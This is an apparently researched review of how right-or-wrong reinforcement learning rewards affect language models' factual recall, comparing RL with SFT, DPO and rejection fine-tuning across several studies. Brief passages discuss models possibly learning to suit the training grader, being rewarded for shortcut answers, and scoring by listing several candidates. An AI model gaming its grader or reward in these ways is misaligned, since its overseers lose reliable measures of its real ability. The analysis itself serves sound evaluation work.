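### At most one bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking out one town from 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. SFT supplies all ten at once by giving the town's name.

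This argument appears in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added parameters. In RL on mathematics problems, even the smallest version of LoRA performed as well as training the full model. Schulman and colleagues had expected this because RL supplies so little information to store. Their run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so at one bit per rollout the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. The smallest LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

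The bound comes from splitting a policy-gradient update into two parts. The first is the direction that makes the sampled answer more probable. The model can compute this from its own weights and output, so it contains no new information about which answers are correct. The second is the advantage, a single number computed from the reward, which carries all the new information. A model that never earns a reward therefore gets none. The bound applies only to policy-gradient methods, since other kinds of RL could extract more from each attempt.

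Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that a right-or-wrong mark provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At other success rates the mark is more predictable, so it provides less information, on average about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%. Forty attempts at a question with a 0.1% success rate provide less than half a bit in total, while singling out the answer takes about ten bits.

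The information behind these averages arrives unevenly. When an answer with a one in 1,024 chance earns a reward, the model gets the full ten bits at once, because it now has the right town in its own output. Each failure gives it almost no information. A model that keeps drawing from the same 1,024 towns, and learns nothing from groups of attempts that all fail, needs 1,024 attempts on average to get its first success. The blogger bledden tested this kind of prediction in 60 small training runs on memorizing one of N values, and reports in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* that the theory held.

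Ord's main concern is the amount of compute required. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one reward, while pretraining supplies perhaps three bits with every token. Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* separates the compute needed to produce a sample from the information in it. For short factual answers, such as those Yang and colleagues' models gave without reasoning, the compute problem nearly disappears, but each sample still provides little information.

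### Why does RL work at all?

In July 2026, Beren, a machine-learning researcher and blogger, asked why RL works if it supplies so few bits. RL can improve a language model noticeably in as few as ten update steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. SFT on a model's own successful rollouts usually gives worse results than RL, even though it provides a training target at every token.

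Beren argues that a reward's few bits of information are useful because they all concern whether the model succeeded. Most of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a sentence, which are noise for any one task. RL can therefore improve a model a lot if the model needs only a small, specific change. It can't teach a model language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits, and it needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time.

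Beren calls the explanation speculative, and it fits reasoning better than facts. Most tokens in a long solution matter little to the result, so a reward for the result filters out a lot of irrelevant detail. When the whole answer is "Lübeck", SFT has almost no irrelevant wording to learn from, so the information it provides is also relevant.

But a small change could still improve factual answers. Suppose a model often recalls the right town but gives a more famous one instead. Giving the weaker memory more weight could correct thousands of answers and might take only a few bits of information. Storing 10,000 unrelated birthplaces, at ten bits each, would take 100,000 bits. Yang and colleagues' training made 400,000 attempts on their larger question sets, so at a maximum of one bit per attempt, the reward could in theory supply enough information even for that. In practice, the model succeeds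 too rarely on facts it lacks for it to learn them this way.

### Slow or impossible?

None of this proves that RL can't teach a model a new fact. As long as p, the probability of the correct answer, is above zero, the average update raises it, and with enough attempts the model will produce that answer. RL and SFT have the same goal when each question has one correct answer. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that taking the logarithm of p changes only the slope of the objective, not where its maximum lies.

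The KL penalty isn't usually much of an obstacle either. In Li and Liu's ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^(1/β). The 36-fold increase in the Brandhorst example corresponds to a β of about 0.28. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which would allow a 72-billion-fold increase, enough to take an answer from one in a billion to about 99%. Yang and colleagues used a far weaker penalty of 0.001. GRPO's rescaled rewards change these figures but not the conclusion that the best model under the penalty could give the correct answer, even though training has no realistic way of reaching that model.

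So these arguments only limit how fast a model can learn from a right-or-wrong reward. They don't establish how many correct answers it needs in order to learn, or whether correct answers to one question help it with another. An experiment from November 2026 measures both, though it doesn't test factual knowledge.

### Counting successes in a puzzle

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games they had generated, so they knew exactly how often any given action appeared in each model's training data. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters, and the largest had 85 million.

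In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failure looks the same in either case, so the player has to decide when to give up on the key. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two, so the best policy is to switch to the hammer after the second failure.

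The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then applied GRPO with a reward for leaving the room. When the switch appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL kept reinforcing the use of the key, which usually worked, and cut the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

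The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was its expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt made the switch and won. The researchers calculated this number from the starting model, before any RL. Across 400 runs, those with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning to switch, those with about 35 had a 50% chance, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance.

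The number of groups explained results that the number of attempts could not. Given the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little to the first, so larger groups waste some successes. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one to ten.

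With extra training, models also learned in some of the cases that had looked hopeless. For the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions, the researchers increased the training budget four-fold or eight-fold, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer than that, they estimate that a 50% chance of learning it would take about 40 times the original budget. This is good evidence that rarity slows learning in RL but does not make it impossible.

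The learning also spread from one rule to others. The models played under nine such rules, each with a different obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs at various levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules and 53 learned to on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

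The study concerns actions in a puzzle, which differs from answering factual questions in two ways. First, the game names both tools, so a model with the right habit can work out what to do with an obstacle it has never practised on, but it can't work out from a habit where an unfamiliar botanist was born. Second, using the key earns a reward on most chests, while answering "Hamburg" doesn't earn one on the Brandhorst question. RL could still strengthen a habit of naming the largest port if that answer is often right for other people. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also warn that the figure of 35 is specific to their puzzles and training recipe. For example, a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed.

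Still, their way of counting is useful for facts. If each of 10,000 training questions had a 0.1% chance of a correct answer per rollout, eight passes with five rollouts per question would produce 80,000 groups, about 400 of them containing a correct answer. Those 400 successes would all reinforce a habit of recall that the questions shared. They would be nearly useless if each answer had to be learned separately, because about 96% of the questions would never get a single success. The gains that Yang and colleagues measured on new questions have to depend on something those questions share with the training questions, since a question outside the training set gets no successful groups.

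## What happens when a model is rewarded for correct factual answers?

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment so that neither written reasoning nor memorised training answers could easily explain the gains. They trained three open models: Llama-3.1-8B and one model of about 7 billion parameters from each of the OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each question asked for a single fact, and the model had to reply with a name or similarly short answer, without first writing out any reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each reply with the reference answer and scored it 1 or 0. Its grades agreed with those of human graders on 92% of a sample of 200 replies.

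The researchers took 10,000 training questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA, and used the same training settings throughout. They compared greedy answers to other questions before and after RL.

Yang and colleagues removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question, because a gain on those would mean little. For each test question, they retrieved the ten most similar training questions and had Qwen2.5-72B decide whether any of them asked for the same fact. For example, they would drop "In what year did the RMS Titanic sink?" if the training set included "When did the Titanic go down?". They dropped 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, 511 of 11,313 from TriviaQA, 322 of 9,011 from PopQA and 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA.

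The filter is fairly narrow. It keeps a test question about who wrote the Harry Potter books even if the training set includes one about which author created Hermione Granger, because the two questions have different subjects. A model that learned one answer might well do better on the other. But exact repeats made up less than 9% of every test set, so related questions like these probably explain only a small part of a large gain.

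### How much did accuracy rise?

The gains on Natural Questions were large. The table gives the share of test questions that each model's greedy answer got right.

| Model | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 46.4% | 16.2 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 22.8% | 36.9% | 14.1 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 | 59% |

For Llama, this amounts to about 540 more correct answers on 3,300 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, also improved.

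All three relative gains on Natural Questions, though, are about twice the 27% average across models and question sets, so the gains elsewhere must have been much smaller. Part of the reason is that a higher starting score leaves less room for a relative gain. Llama already answered 64% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and a relative gain of 54% would have taken it to almost 99%.

Training on one question set also improved accuracy on another in nearly every combination that Yang and colleagues tried. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one set, since Google searches, trivia questions and PopQA's templates differ a lot in wording and subject.

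The exception was SimpleQA, where Llama started at 5% and RL did little for any of the three models. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. The models answered too few questions correctly to get enough rewards to learn from, and the facts were largely beyond what models of this size know. The transfer results favour the second reason. A model trained on TriviaQA gets plenty of rewards, and its recall improves on Natural Questions and PopQA, yet it still gains little on SimpleQA, which a shortage of rewards can't explain.

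Other experiments found much smaller effects. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested six open models that reasoned before answering. After two passes over 3,609 questions, they gained only about 3.2 points on TriviaQA on average. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 750 questions at a time, with a reward of half a point for answering "I don't know". When that reply was then blocked, the models' accuracy on new questions was within half a percentage point of where it had started.

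These results don't contradict Yang and colleagues, because the training was different. Yue and Vance used less than a tenth as many questions as the larger runs, a KL penalty 200 times as strong, and a reward that also taught the models when to abstain. Still, the comparison shows that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't reliably bring gains of 13 to 16 points. Nobody has yet worked out which of these differences in training most affects the size of the gain.

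### Would other training on the same questions do as well?

Yang and colleagues compared RL with three other ways of using the same questions. Suppose that the Brandhorst question is in the training set:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate the reference answer, "Lübeck".
- **Rejection fine-tuning** samples five answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate one of the correct ones. If all five are wrong, it skips the question for that round. Yang and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds, sampling new answers each time.
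- **Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer here was the reference, "Lübeck", and the rejected one was the most common wrong answer among 16 samples, which would usually be "Hamburg".

On Natural Questions, only RL produced large gains that lasted. With SFT, the models quickly reached high accuracy on the training questions but barely improved on the test questions, so they had learned little beyond the training answers. DPO left accuracy flat on all three models. Rejection fine-tuning brought small gains for Qwen and OLMo, but Llama's accuracy collapsed after an early peak.

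DPO's failure may come from its objective, which depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's, compared with the starting model. If the rejected answer, Hamburg, falls from 50% to 5% while the preferred answer, Lübeck, stays at 10%, the objective improves substantially. But the lost probability could go to Bremen, making it the new greedy answer.

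On PopQA, RL's advantage over SFT nearly disappeared for one model, Qwen, which scored 22.3% after RL and 22.1% after SFT, a difference of about 17 questions out of almost 8,700. PopQA fills a small number of question templates with different names, so its training and test questions look alike. By training a model to imitate reference answers, SFT may teach it what kind of answer fits each template, which could help with new names too.

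The poor results of rejection fine-tuning also need careful interpretation, because it trains only on correct answers, while RL also makes wrong answers less likely when a group contains both right and wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model needs this negative feedback for stable gains. But Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* and found that negative feedback mattered little.

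They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 PopQA questions and tested it on 208 others, all of which it had answered wrongly in three attempts. The training and test questions asked about different kinds of relation, so a model trained on questions about authors might face test questions about capitals. They then varied only the training method:

| Method | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on supplied answers | 0.96% |
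| Rejection fine-tuning, answers sampled once at the start | 2.4% |
| GRPO, answers sampled once at the start | 3.4% |
| GRPO, answers resampled once per pass | 7.7% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, answers resampled for every batch | 9.6% |
| GRPO, answers resampled for every update | 10.1% |

The last two rows are statistically indistinguishable. Training on fresh answers from the current model raised accuracy, whether or not the wrong answers were included. Yang and colleagues' rejection fine-tuning resampled only between rounds, so outdated training data could partly explain why it did worse. With 208 test questions, 10.1% is only 21 correct answers, but the gap between one-time and constant resampling is large enough to take seriously.

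### Which wrong answers did RL fix?

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues took test questions that each model had answered incorrectly under greedy decoding before RL. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the model before RL and counted the correct ones to measure the question's accessibility. They then checked how many of these questions the model answered correctly under greedy decoding after RL.

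On Natural Questions, this repair rate rose steeply with accessibility. RL fixed 6–13% of the questions with no correct answers among the 128 samples and about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers. For questions with 65 or more, the rate was always above 62% and peaked at over 93%. A model that gives Lübeck a probability of 10% would produce it about 13 times in 128 samples, so the Brandhorst question would have a roughly even chance of repair. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA.

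A greedy answer can be wrong even when more than half of the samples are right, because the probability of the correct answer can be split among several wordings. If "Lübeck" has a probability of 30%, "The city of Lübeck" 25% and "Hamburg" 40%, most samples are correct but greedy decoding produces "Hamburg". In such cases the model was already close to answering correctly, and RL needed to change little.

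The model was not rewarded on any of these test questions during training, so RL must have changed something more general. To correct the answer to the Brandhorst question, RL has to make Lübeck more probable than Hamburg without any feedback on either town. Making the model more confident in the answers it already ranks highest would only make Hamburg more probable and leave the greedy answer unchanged. For the same reason, taking the most common of up to 64 sampled answers barely changed accuracy.

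Something in the model must therefore already distinguish the two answers. It may be the internal signal that Gekhman and colleagues detected with probes, which often ranked the correct answer above wrong answers the model was more likely to give. RL on 10,000 other questions might teach the model to give that signal more weight when it answers. This is speculation, since the repair rates don't measure what changed inside the model, but a shared mechanism like this would explain why the improvement carries over to new people and places.

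Most of the 13-to-16-point gains in accuracy came from questions whose correct answers had already appeared in the samples. In the two training sets that Yang and colleagues checked, about 18% of questions had no correct answer in 128 samples. If the share was similar among the Natural Questions test questions, getting 6–13% of such questions right would add only one or two points to a model's accuracy. If the share was 30%, it would add at most four points.

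Repair rates also leave out the questions that a model answered correctly before RL and wrongly afterwards. Yue and Vance counted changes in both directions. When they trained models with graders that had the correct answers, 1.5–2% of answers changed from wrong to right, and 1.1–1.5% changed from right to wrong. Yang and colleagues' gains of 13 to 16 points are net of any such losses. RL must therefore have fixed at least 16–23% of the Natural Questions that each model first got wrong, and more if it also made some correct answers wrong.

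### How many samples does the model need?

Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL on the full test sets, for k up to 256. On Natural Questions, one or two samples from a trained model contained a correct answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples from the same model before RL. For a single question, this would be like raising the chance that a sample is correct from about 4% to 50%, because 16 samples with a 4% chance each include at least one correct answer about half the time.

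The trained models stayed clearly ahead up to 64 samples, but the gap narrowed substantially as the number of samples approached 256. TriviaQA and PopQA produced similar curves. This narrowing is what one would expect from redistribution, and Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that the original model could already produce most of the answers gained through RL, given enough attempts.

Taken alone, the narrowing gap is weaker evidence of existing knowledge than it looks. Guessing can also produce a high pass@256, so the two curves can meet at large k even if the original model did not hold the facts. If the gap narrows without closing, the trained model may also be giving some answers that the original model would practically never have given.

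The separation of training and test facts makes a stronger case. RL couldn't learn from its reward where a particular person in the test set was born, so it can't have stored that fact directly. It could have improved the model's recall, guessing or phrasing, and the curves don't distinguish these. But because Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on facts absent from the training set, their results don't settle whether RL also stored some new facts from the training questions.

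### Training only on questions the model never got right

The most surprising result concerns which training questions are useful. One would expect the best questions to be those a model sometimes gets right, since they reliably produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Yang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with all three models. Before RL, they sampled 128 answers to every training question and sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. They then trained separate models on subsets of equal size, leaving out questions with one or two correct answers because they considered these too hard to tell from noise.

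| Training questions | Correct answers among 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answers | 0 | 83% |
| Partly accessible | 3–64 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65 or more | 31% |

The last column shows the accuracy gain from training on each subset as a share of the gain from training on all the questions, averaged over models and question sets. If Llama on Natural Questions matched these averages, training on the questions with no correct answers would raise its accuracy by about 13 points, compared with 11 for the partly accessible questions and 5 for the highly accessible ones. Training on a larger subset that combined the first two groups recovered the full gain.

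Yang and colleagues summarise this by saying that the hardest questions, about 18% of the training data, "drive" about 83% of the gain. That figure is the share of the gain a model achieves when it trains on those questions alone. The shares for the three groups of questions, each measured this way, add up to 184%, so they can't be parts of one total. The 83% therefore doesn't imply that the other 82% of the data contributed only 17%.

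Measuring what the hardest questions contribute to the full run would require removing them and seeing how much accuracy falls, but the table allows a rough estimate. Training on the partly accessible questions without the hardest ones recovers 70% of the gain, so removing the hardest questions from the full set would probably reduce the gain by no more than about 30%. The hardest questions are very effective training data, but the model can learn most of the same thing from easier ones.

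The large overlap fits the idea that RL teaches a general habit of recall. The amount of data seems to matter little, since less than a fifth of the questions is enough for most of the gain. Training on the highly accessible questions, which the models usually answered correctly from the start, still produced almost a third of the gain, so that part apparently doesn't require practice at recalling difficult facts.

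Zhang and colleagues provide independent support. They chose 731 training questions whose subject and answer never appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. For each test question, the subject and answer appeared together in Dolma more than 100 times. RL on the rare facts still helped Qwen3-8B recall the common ones, and it raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 0% to 7%.

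Qwen3 wasn't trained on Dolma, so the models may have seen some of the rare facts elsewhere. If they hadn't, then even correct guesses about unknown facts can teach a model something useful for recalling known ones. This would weaken Yang and colleagues' interpretation of their own data study, that training on the hardest questions helps because the models hold those facts in a suppressed form. However, the reward accepted any response containing a correct name, so a model could also have earned more reward by naming several candidates.

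### How can a question with no correct answers teach anything?

Yang and colleagues tracked the average reward on questions that a model had answered wrongly in all 128 attempts before RL. It started near zero and rose steadily in all three models. The rise is surprising because each question gets only 40 attempts during training, and GRPO gets no signal from the reward when every answer in a group is wrong.

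Part of the explanation is that the model may already be able to answer some of the questions Yang and colleagues call "inaccessible". A model could miss a question 128 times in a row and still have a 1 or 2% chance of answering it correctly on each attempt. Questions near that rate probably supply most of the early successes in training.

Having many questions also helps. At an average success rate of 0.2%, about 144 of the 72,000 attempts across 1,800 questions would succeed even if the model never improved.

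However, the model improves during training. A correct answer to one question can strengthen recall in general, which makes later correct answers more likely, even on questions the model has so far failed. By the eighth pass, the model is quite different from the one that failed a question 128 times.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured this kind of growth in their puzzle world. After 100 updates in runs that presented each problem eight times, the chance of a rare winning move had grown about six-fold on the problems the model was practising and about 2.5-fold on problems it had never seen. In runs without repeated problems, the chance on unseen problems fell to 0.7 of its starting value. Nine of ten attempts succeeded with one continuous run, but only three of ten did when the same amount of training was split into eight short runs, each starting again from the original model. Early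 successes evidently matter because later training can build on them.

A model with only one thing to learn doesn't get this help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, so the results don't cleanly measure a threshold, but they illustrate how a model can fail to learn a rare answer when no other successes make that answer more likely.

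Clay and colleagues could teach models even very improbable quotations by giving partial credit for text close to the target. Most facts have no obvious equivalent, because an answer spelled almost like "Lübeck" is no closer to being the right town.

The reward may be rising because the model is getting better at recall in general, or because it finds the right answer to a particular question by chance and then memorises it. The reward curve can't distinguish between these explanations. Only a general improvement in recall would help with new questions, so the 83% recovery on the test set is better evidence of it than the reward curve is.

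This result also makes it less likely that the failure on SimpleQA came from a lack of rewards. Llama initially answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. If its sampled answers were about as accurate, the 80,000 attempts in a training run would include about 4,000 correct ones, although many would be repeated successes on the same questions. Training on the hardest questions from the other sets worked even though they would supply far fewer correct answers at the start, perhaps a few hundred. More likely, Llama has stored few of the facts needed for SimpleQA's test questions, so better recall helps less there than on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it has stored many.

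### Are hard questions always the best ones to train on?

The highly accessible questions have the opposite problem from the hardest ones. As the model improves, it answers them correctly every time, so their groups stop producing useful updates. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on school mathematics problems. With the easiest tenth of the problems, only 4–8% of training steps had mixed results, compared with 30–40% for the hardest tenth. Training on the hardest problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points, while training on the easiest raised it by 3 to 15.

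But "hardest" is relative to the model and the question set. These models already solved most of the problems, so even the hardest tenth probably included many that they could sometimes solve. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found the reverse with models specialised in mathematics. Problems that a model failed in all eight initial attempts were the least useful, and training on only easy and medium problems worked better than training on everything. Training on a single hard problem sometimes made the model worse.

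The damage often came from correct answers that the model reached in the wrong way. On one geometry problem, it wrote "40" without using any of the angles in the figure, and the reward reinforced this shortcut. A one-word factual answer includes no written reasoning that the reward could corrupt, which may be why very hard questions did no such harm in Yang and colleagues' experiment. They advise developers to favour questions that the model rarely or never gets right, provided the set as a whole isn't too hard. That advice is based on short factual answers from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the mathematics results are a good reason not to apply it to training with long written reasoning.

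## Are the gains recovered facts, or better guesses and better-shaped answers?

A model can score higher on factual questions without recalling any more facts. It may word the same answers in a way the grader accepts more often, or it may get better at guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute their gains to better recall of stored facts, so we need to know how much of those gains could come from wording or guessing instead.

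### The right answer in the wrong form

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA questions and let the model reason before it answered. The reward depended on the final answer:

- 1 if it matched a reference answer exactly
- 0.5 if it only contained a reference answer
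- 0 otherwise

The model also lost 0.1 if it left out the markers required around its answer. On the Brandhorst question, "Lübeck" would earn 1 and "She was born in Lübeck" would earn 0.5. A model that always answered in full sentences could therefore double its reward by learning to be brief.

Ma and Hewitt measured accuracy in two ways. Exact match ignores details such as capital letters, but it marks "She was born in Lübeck" wrong if the reference answer is "Lübeck". For the looser measure, GPT-5-mini extracts the answer that the response gives most confidently, which counts as correct if it contains a reference answer. This accepts long answers but prevents a model from scoring by listing several guesses. HotpotQA, in the third row, has questions that require combining several facts.

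| Question set | Exact match, before and after RL | Gain in points | Looser measure, before and after RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5%, 63.6% | 27.1 | 60.1%, 70.0% | 9.9 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0%, 18.2% | 12.2 | 30.7%, 34.9% | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5%, 17.0% | 9.5 | 25.5%, 27.6% | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8%, 3.3% | 1.5 | 3.5%, 4.1% | 0.6 |

Before RL, about 24% of the model's TriviaQA answers were correct by the looser measure but failed exact match. After RL, about 6% did. Better wording therefore accounts for roughly 17 points of the 27-point gain in exact match, and only the other 10 can reflect better recall. On Natural Questions, wording accounts for 8 of the 12 points gained. The gain on SimpleQA by the looser measure was too small to distinguish from chance.

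The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the trained model's prompt, its exact-match score on Natural Questions fell by 3.1 points while the looser score rose by 1.6. The model was apparently finding more of the right answers but wording them less neatly.

They also compared RL with two kinds of supervised training. In the first, they sampled reasoning and answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. This raised the looser score by 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions, much less than RL did. In the second, they trained the model on the reference answers with only a stock phrase in place of reasoning. About 26% of its TriviaQA answers then contained a reference answer. Losing the reasoning explains only part of this drop, because the original model still scored 45% by the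 looser measure when made to answer without reasoning.

### Does the grader favour the trained model?

Yang and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem because their grader, Qwen2.5-72B, could accept a correct answer in different words. But they used the same grader for training and testing, so a model could learn to word correct answers in ways that this grader accepts. The model's measured accuracy would then rise faster than its recall.

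Their human check allows a rough test. Human annotators and six models graded 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after, split evenly between Llama and Qwen and between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows how many answers each accepted.

| Grader | Accepted before RL | Accepted after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the grader used in training | 45 | 59 | 14 |
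| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

No model accepted an answer that the humans rejected. Yang and colleagues cite this and Qwen's closer agreement with humans after RL as evidence that the trained models weren't exploiting the grader. It is good evidence that they weren't getting wrong answers marked as correct. However, agreement would also rise if the models had learned to word correct answers to suit Qwen. Qwen wrongly rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers (20%) before RL and 5 of 64 (8%) afterwards.

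Yang and colleagues suggest that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade. If so, the other graders should also have made fewer mistakes after RL. DeepSeek did, but GPT-5 wrongly rejected nine answers both before and after RL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected slightly more after. When graded by four of the five models that had no part in the training, the gains were 6 to 9 points, close to the human figure.

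The sample is small, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether the questions were the same before and after RL. If they were different, chance could easily move the 8-point human figure by more than 10 points either way, so the sample can't show how much the models improved. The rates of wrongly rejected answers are more useful, because they don't require the questions to match. Applying them to the full Natural Questions results shrinks the gains from 13–16 points to about 10–13. The grader therefore probably inflated the improvement somewhat, but most of it remains.

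### Why did an exact-match reward teach so little?

Yang and colleagues also trained the three models on Natural Questions with a reward for exact matches only. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points for Llama, 1.4 for OLMo and 3.7 for Qwen, compared with 13 to 16 points when the rewards came from Qwen2.5-72B. They attribute the smaller gains to sparse rewards, because under exact matching a correct answer in different words earns no reward.

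This probably isn't the whole explanation, because training only on questions with no correct answers in 128 samples also starts with very few rewards, yet it recovered 83% of the full gain on average. A low starting reward doesn't seem to prevent learning when the grader marks the correct answers that do appear as correct.

The exact-match result is evidence against another explanation, that the larger gain came mainly from learning which forms of answer Qwen2.5-72B accepts. Exact matching is stricter about form than grading by any model, and Qwen should also accept answers in the reference wording. If bad form had lowered the original models' scores by 13 to 16 points, exact-match training should have recovered much of that. The prompt already asked for a single name, as concisely as possible, so these models probably had less to gain from tidier wording than GPT-OSS-20B did.

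A third explanation seems at least as likely: exact matching gives misleading feedback. Suppose that three of five rollouts say "Hamburg", one says "Lübeck" and one says "Lübeck, Germany". Exact matching rewards only "Lübeck", so GRPO penalizes "Lübeck, Germany" as much as "Hamburg". If every correct rollout says "Lübeck, Germany", no rollout earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. The problem is worse on Natural Questions because it has only about 1.2 reference answers per question, compared with almost 14 in TriviaQA (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*).

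A cleaner experiment would train with one grader and test with several others, including people, on the same questions before and after.

### Learning to guess

A correct, well-worded answer may still be a guess. If most of the composers in a question set are German, a model can correctly answer some new questions about composers' nationalities by saying "German" more often. Removing training facts from the test set doesn't prevent this, because the pattern also applies to people who never appear in the training questions.

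*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found that such patterns matter a lot. The paper studied methods that search for the best prompt to draw facts out of BERT, an older language model. These methods tune the prompt on one set of facts and test it on others, using fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Researchers had assumed that the training facts couldn't help with the test facts, since you can't work out John Donne's birthplace from Dante's.

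But a program that always gave the most common training answer for each kind of question got 17.3% of the test facts right. A simple classifier that also used the words in each name got 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues even found prompts that drew correct answers from a network with random weights, which had not been trained on any text.

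They then called a test fact "easy" if the classifier or a BERT model trained from random weights could predict it from the training facts, and "hard" otherwise. Compared with handwritten prompts, their best tuned prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. Because about 70% of the facts were hard, the hard facts still accounted for roughly a third of the total improvement. The tuned prompts seem to have improved both guessing and recall.

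RL changes the model's weights, so it could learn patterns like these too. For example, the model could learn to guess answers it saw in training. Lewis and colleagues found that 64% of the test answers in Natural Questions and 72% of those in TriviaQA also appear as answers in the training sets. They trained BART, an older language model, to answer Natural Questions without documents. On new questions, it got 10.2% right if the answer had appeared in training and 0.8% if it hadn't. BART learned by imitation, not RL, and answers that recur may also be better known, so the gap may not all come from guessing. But Yang and colleagues' filter keeps test questions that share an answer with a training question, so a similar effect could contribute to their gains. They could check this by reporting the gains separately for answers that did and didn't appear in training.

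Two of their results limit how much of the gain better guessing can explain. Training on TriviaQA improved accuracy on Natural Questions, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned to guess TriviaQA's common answers. RL also barely changed SimpleQA scores, which better guessing in general should have raised a little. The second result is weaker evidence because SimpleQA was built from questions that strong models got wrong, and those are likely to be hard to guess.

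### Tests that separate guessing from recall

One test is to train and evaluate on different kinds of fact, as Zhang and colleagues did with PopQA. Their training questions asked for a director, screenwriter, genre, producer or author, while their 208 test questions asked about other relations, including composers (100 questions), fathers (27) and capitals (19). Learning that many films are dramas doesn't help a model name a capital, so the rise from 0% to 10.1% on the test questions is the best evidence so far that RL improves something other than guesses about particular kinds of fact.

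This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Another 25 test questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, which a model can sometimes guess from a name or by choosing a common answer. Lucky guesses on those 25 could make up a fair part of the 21 correct answers. Responses could also run to 10,000 tokens, long enough for the model to earn rewards by naming several candidates. Extracting a single answer, as Ma and Hewitt do, would prevent this.

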